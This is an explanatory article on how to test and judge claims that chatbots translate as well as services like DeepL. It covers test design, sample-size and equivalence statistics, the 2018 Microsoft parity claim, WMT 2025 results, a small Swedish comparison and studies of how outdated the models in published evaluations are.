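| Versions | a dated snapshot of the chatbot, and the quality-optimised model of the translation service it uses now |
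| Date | both systems translate everything on December 1 and 2, 2026 |
| Prompt | one fixed request, printed in full, with the company's glossary attached |
| Thinking mode | medium effort |
| Languages | English into Polish |
| Text type | pump instructions that staff wrote in November 2026 |
| Measure | average score from 0 to 100, given by professional medical translators |
| Margin | the two averages lie within 3 points of each other |

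The margin should be the smallest difference that would change the decision. The company has calculated that a loss of more than three points would cost more in corrections than the chatbot saves. Because dangerous errors hardly affect an average, the company adds a separate claim that the chatbot makes such an error in fewer than one segment in 1,000. Supporting that claim takes about 3,000 segments with no dangerous errors, because a system with a rate of exactly one in 1,000 would still translate 3,000 segments without one about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

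Published tests often leave these details out. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to extract them from papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. Of the papers they could read in full, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. Among those that tested a model with a thinking mode, 21.2% mentioned whether it was on. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, which includes the model snapshot, the test date, the reasoning setting and the tools the model could use.

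### Five checks

The more of these checks a claim passes, the more trust it deserves. The checks are in the order a tester would have to deal with them.

1. The texts are newer than the models. A model may have seen older texts together with their translations. The safest rule is to use texts written after the release of the newest model in the test, and to switch off web search, which could find a published translation. "New" needs care. For its 2025 test from Japanese, WMT chose two stories that a public archive had only recently put online, but Kocmi and colleagues date the stories themselves to 1938 and 1942.

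2. People score both translations of the same segment without knowing which system produced them. The same person should score both, in random order and with the surrounding text in view. Raters also need written rules for predictable disputes. In 2025, for example, some WMT raters marked every word of a Serbian translation as an error because it was in the Latin alphabet instead of the Cyrillic one. Their scores for these segments ranged from 10 to 90.

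3. No contestant acts as judge. If people can score only part of the material, an AI judge can score the rest, but it should come from a company with no system in the test, and the tester should compare its scores with the human ones. For WMT's automatic ranking in 2025, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A were judges as well as contestants. There is little sign of favouritism in the scores for Egyptian Arabic that Kocmi and colleagues published: GPT-4.1 scored its own translations 5.7 points higher than Command A did, and Gemini's 5.0 points higher. Both judges made a worse mistake. They gave the commercial engine ONLINE-B 67 and 70 points, and human raters gave it 1.7.

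4. The tester has no stake in the result. The tester should fix the measure, the margin and the number of segments in advance, and publish the texts, translations and individual scores. Even WMT's organisers include employees of Cohere, Google and Microsoft, and Cohere's in-house staff scored the English–Italian translations in 2025, when three Cohere models were in the comparison. All three finished outside the top cluster, and anyone can recalculate the results from the published scores.

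5. Someone has repeated the test on the current versions. A new version of either system may change the result in either direction, so an old test can only suggest what to look for.

### How many segments a test needs

The number of segments a test needs depends on how much the difference between the two systems' scores varies from one segment to the next. If its standard deviation is s, and the tester wants to detect a true average difference of d, the number is

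n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of wrongly finding a difference between equal systems at one in 20. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means it will detect a true difference of d four times out of five.

Suppose s, the standard deviation of the difference between two systems' scores on a segment, is 30 points. Tencent's raters disagreed with each other by about 15.6 points on the same translation, which alone would give a standard deviation of about 22. The rest of s would come from the systems, since each does better on some segments than on others. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 282 segments (7.84 × (30/5)²), and a difference of 2 points about 1,764 (7.84 × (30/2)²).

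Adding a second rater for every segment would reduce s to about 25.6 and the 2-point test to about 1,290 segments, but each system would then need about 2,580 scores instead of 1,764. With a fixed budget, it is better to use one rater per segment and score more segments.

#### Segments from the same document

The formula assumes that every segment is separate evidence. Segments from the same document are not, because a system that misunderstands a story's narrator will make related errors on every page. If each document has m segments and the score differences within a document have a correlation of r, then n segments are worth only

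n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. The table applies this to the English texts in WMT's 2025 test, with an assumed correlation of 0.1.

| Text type | Segments | Documents | Equivalent independent segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| News | 94 | 14 | 60 |
| Social media | 91 | 9 | 48 |
| Literary | 85 | 2 | 17 |

The two literary documents make up a quarter of the segments, and therefore of the average, but provide very little independent evidence. An average over all 332 segments is about as precise as one over 134 independent segments. With a standard deviation of 30, a test on all 332 could reliably detect a difference of about 7 points, compared with 4.6 if the segments were independent. WMT's raters scored only about half of this material, though most segments got two scores. The organisers' significance test compares systems segment by segment, so it may overstate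 the evidence for some of the divisions between clusters.

Test designers can avoid most of this problem by taking one or two segments from each of many documents. With ten segments per document, the 2-point test would need about 3,350 segments instead of 1,764. Raters should still see the text around the segments they score.

### Equality needs its own test

If a test finds no significant difference, the systems may be equally good or the test may be too small. To support a claim of equality, the tester needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference at least as large as the margin. In the pump example, the tester has to reject both the hypothesis that the chatbot is at least 3 points worse and the hypothesis that it is at least 3 points better. Testing each hypothesis at the 5% level is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference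 lies entirely between −3 and +3.

The table shows four invented results with a standard deviation of 30 and independent segments.

| Segments | Chatbot's average lead | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant difference | Equivalent within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | −4.9 to 6.9 | −3.9 to 5.9 | no | no |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | −1.1 to 2.7 | −0.8 to 2.4 | no | yes |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.6 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 4.1 | yes | no |
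| 20,000 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.9 | yes | yes |

The 100-segment test is inconclusive, though it would be truthful to describe its result as "no significant difference" in a press release. In the largest test, the chatbot is better, but by too little to matter to this company.

The company needs about 860 segments for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points if the systems really are equal, and about 1,390 if the chatbot is 1 point behind. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would raise these figures to about 1,930 and 5,560. A hospital or court that only needs to know whether the machine is too much worse can use a non-inferiority test, as the researchers in Seattle did.

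### The human parity claim of 2018

Claims like this are older than chatbots. In 2016 Google described its neural system as "bridging the gap" between human and machine translation, and in 2018 the translation company SDL claimed to have "cracked" translation from Russian into English. The best-documented claim came from Microsoft. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) tested the company's system on WMT's 2017 news texts. They reported that its quality was at parity with professional translations and significantly better than crowd-sourced translations by non-professionals.

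Microsoft's researchers defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the human scores for the two sets of translations. Under this definition, parity is easier to reach with a smaller test. Suppose a machine is really 5 points worse than a translator and the standard deviation is 30. A test with 50 segments would find no significant difference 78% of the time, and each of those results would count as parity. With 282 segments this would happen 20% of the time, and with 1,764 almost never. The Microsoft result may not be an accident of this kind, but the definition could not rule that out.

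Two reassessments followed within months, and both changed the test's conditions, not its size. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had raters compare human and machine translations, both as isolated sentences and as whole documents. The raters preferred the human translation more strongly when they read whole documents. Some errors, such as a company's name changing halfway through an article, can't be seen in a single sentence.

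*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) questions the choice of texts and raters as well as the missing context. Part of the Chinese test material had been translated from English news. Translated text tends to be simpler, and the machine was translating it back into English. On texts first written in Chinese, the human translations were still better than the machine's, and professional translators saw a clearer difference between the two than non-experts did.

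WMT has since adopted most of these corrections. Its raters see several segments of a document together, and its texts were originally written in the source language. Under those conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat the commissioned human translation in ten of the 16 translation directions in 2025. Machine translation thus reached the level Microsoft had claimed about seven years after the announcement, in some languages and against one hired translation each.

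### Did DeepL and Google Translate lose everywhere in 2025?

One claim about commercial services based on WMT's results is stronger than the data can support. Dranch wrote in the slides *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that large language models had beaten the commercial engines, including Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex, in every task. Dranch noted on the same slide that WMT hides the brand names. Dranch co-wrote the WMT findings and may know which engines were tested, but readers cannot check.

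The competition included three commercial services, ONLINE-B, ONLINE-G and ONLINE-W. Human raters scored only ONLINE-B, in six of the 16 directions.

| From English into | ONLINE-B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 90.6 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.0 |
| Japanese | 78.0 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| Bhojpuri | 67.2 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Estonian | 60.2 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 |
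| Icelandic | 51.8 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.7 | 60.6 | 77.0 | 55.7 |

Gemini and GPT-4.1 beat ONLINE-B in all six, but ONLINE-B beat Claude 4 in Serbian, Estonian and Icelandic. In Serbian, ONLINE-B also scored higher than the human translation, which got 88.7. ONLINE-B's score of 1.7 in Egyptian Arabic probably has little to do with accuracy, since Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect.

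There is no human evidence for the claim in the other ten directions. The organisers used automatic scores to choose which systems people would rate, and reserved the first eight places in each direction for smaller open models. From English into Czech, people rated three of these smaller models but not ONLINE-B, which had better automatic scores than all three.

Another problem is that a company's name, such as Yandex, doesn't show which design its system uses. *Yandex Submission to the WMT25 General Machine Translation Task*, by Karpachev, Enikeeva and colleagues, describes the company's entry as a purely language-model system built on its general model, YandexGPT. The entry scored 72.0 from English into Russian, against 70.5 for the human translation. It may not be the system behind Yandex's public translation service.

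Even the Serbian scores are less certain than they look. When a machine translation researcher with experience as a translator rescored 40 of the documents, ONLINE-B's score on them fell from 84.0 to 70.7 and Claude 4's from 85.9 to 63.2, reversing their order. Gemini's score barely changed, from 89.3 to 87.4.

The scores do support the narrower claim that in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 translated better than one unnamed commercial engine in the six translation directions where people scored its output. Customers of Google, DeepL and Yandex can't tell whether that engine is the one they use.

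### A Swedish test with three texts

Small tests by websites and magazines are often more recent than any research. *DeepL gjorde minst fel när AI-översättning testades* ("DeepL made the fewest errors when AI translation was tested", 2026) comes from Textmaskinen, a Swedish site with guides to AI writing tools. On the night of October 15, 2026, its staff had three services translate three short texts from Swedish into English: a product description, a newsletter full of idioms and a paragraph of sales terms.

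| Service | Errors of meaning | Compound words translated part by part | Changes of tone and additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Google Translate | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Google Translate rendered a Swedish idiom for "there's no need to worry" as "there is no cow on the ice". In its version of another passage, the shop had to delay a refund until the goods came back, whereas the original only allowed the shop to do so. ChatGPT got the meaning right but made the texts sound more like advertising, for example by turning "thanks" into "a huge thank you".

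The test does well on several of the checks. The staff wrote at least the sales terms specifically for the test, every service got the same texts, and the article quotes enough of the original texts for a reader to repeat the experiment. It also warns that the figures are not a general ranking.

The headline is still too broad. DeepL and ChatGPT tied on errors of meaning, so DeepL's lead depends on counting "a huge thank you" as an error, which a marketing department might not do. Three texts are also far too few to estimate how often a service makes serious errors. Even if a service made an error of meaning in 63% of such texts, it would have about a 5% chance of making none in three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

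The counting method may also have put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. The staff ran the sales terms through it four times and got four different versions, while DeepL and Google Translate each produced the same translation twice. The staff counted a repeated error only once, so a service that varies its wording has more chances to add new errors to its total. But at least one of ChatGPT's six additions appeared in every run, so variation can't explain them all.

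A test this small can show that a particular failure exists. Google Translate took those idioms literally that night, and anyone can check in a minute whether it still does. The test can't show which service makes fewer errors on Swedish text in general, or on German text.

### What experts expected

Forecasts can also help judge whether the latest results are surprising. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed several hundred machine learning researchers about when AI would reach certain milestones. For translation, the milestone was to perform as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but not trained as a translator, for most kinds of text and most widely used languages. The median forecast was an even chance of this happening by 2024.

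That forecast was about right. In its developers' own test, Microsoft's system was already better than non-professional translators on Chinese–English news in 2018. The exact date of the broader milestone is unknown because it covers many languages and text types, and no yearly competition includes amateur translators. WMT compares systems with professional translations, which is a harder standard, and Gemini 2.5 Pro met it in most translation directions in 2025.

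The same researchers expected a harder milestone to take about 17 years. The system would have to translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts could, using only one document that exists in both languages. Nobody has run a test that matches this description. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than a human on a test of Kalamang, but it had a grammar book and a word list, which the survey question did not allow, and its score was not compared with a team's.

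### How old the tested models are

Three studies have measured how far research lags behind the models. None looks specifically at translation, and much of their material is medical, like the studies of hospital discharge instructions.

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, calculated the age of the newest model in each of 1,845 publications that evaluate language models. The median age was 474 days.

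| Year of publication | Publications | Median age of newest model tested | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026, to November 28 | 732 | 531 days | 97.0% |

Much of the delay in publishing tests of new models comes before a journal receives the manuscript. In the articles with known dates, the model was a median of 299 days old at submission, and publication took another 137 days. Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for a journal, tested models with a median age of 218 days. Using human raters instead of software made no significant difference to the model's age at submission, although only a minority of the papers gave enough detail to tell.

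The most rigorous medical studies use the oldest models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average lag in medicine grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months by mid-2026. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, and 62% of the trials that named a model used a discontinued family. Among studies of model families that were still getting updates, trials lagged no further behind than other designs, though only 22 trials were in this group. This suggests that the lag depends more on the choice of model than on the length of the research.

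Age is only a rough guide to how much the results have changed. Gringras and Salahshoor instead used an index of general ability, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, to compare the model in each paper with the best one available when it was tested. The median difference was 10.45 points, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. For most papers they had to estimate the test date, usually as 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that stated the date, the difference was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates are too late or researchers who report their methods carefully also choose better models.

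Human evaluation does not have to be this slow. In 2026 WMT's organisers released individual scores within about three months of the submission deadline.

### An expiry date for findings

A finding about a named version, such as "GPT-4o scored within 1.6 points of professional translators on Spanish discharge instructions", will always be true of that test, but it eventually stops being good evidence about "chatbots" or "DeepL" today. Testers could print a date with each result after which readers should stop applying it to current systems.

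When a test finds two systems close, a simple rule is to treat the result as evidence about the latest models only until either company replaces its system or six months have passed since the test, whichever comes first. Six months is a judgement. Bin Tareaf and colleagues put the usual life of a model family at six to nine months, and a company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. By this rule, almost all of the 2026 publications in Gabashvili's sample were already out of date as evidence about the newest models when they were published.

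Large differences should last longer. To estimate how long, a tester can divide the low end of the lead's confidence interval by the rate at which the other system has been catching up. Suppose a translation service leads a chatbot by 6 points, with a confidence interval of 2 to 10, and successive versions of the chatbot have gained 4 points a year on it. The lead could be gone in six months. If the interval were 16 to 24 points, the same calculation would give four years, but it would be sensible to rely on the result for at most one year, because progress is uneven and a service may suddenly switch to a different kind of model.

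Updating a result takes less work than producing it. The tester can keep some of the texts unpublished, have the new versions translate them, and ask raters to score the results alongside the old translations. Raters' standards shift with what they see on the screen, so new scores can't be compared with old ones unless the old translations are scored again. About 280 independent segments are enough to check whether a 5-point lead still exists. If anyone entered the texts into a chatbot before the new version was trained, the tester should replace those texts first.
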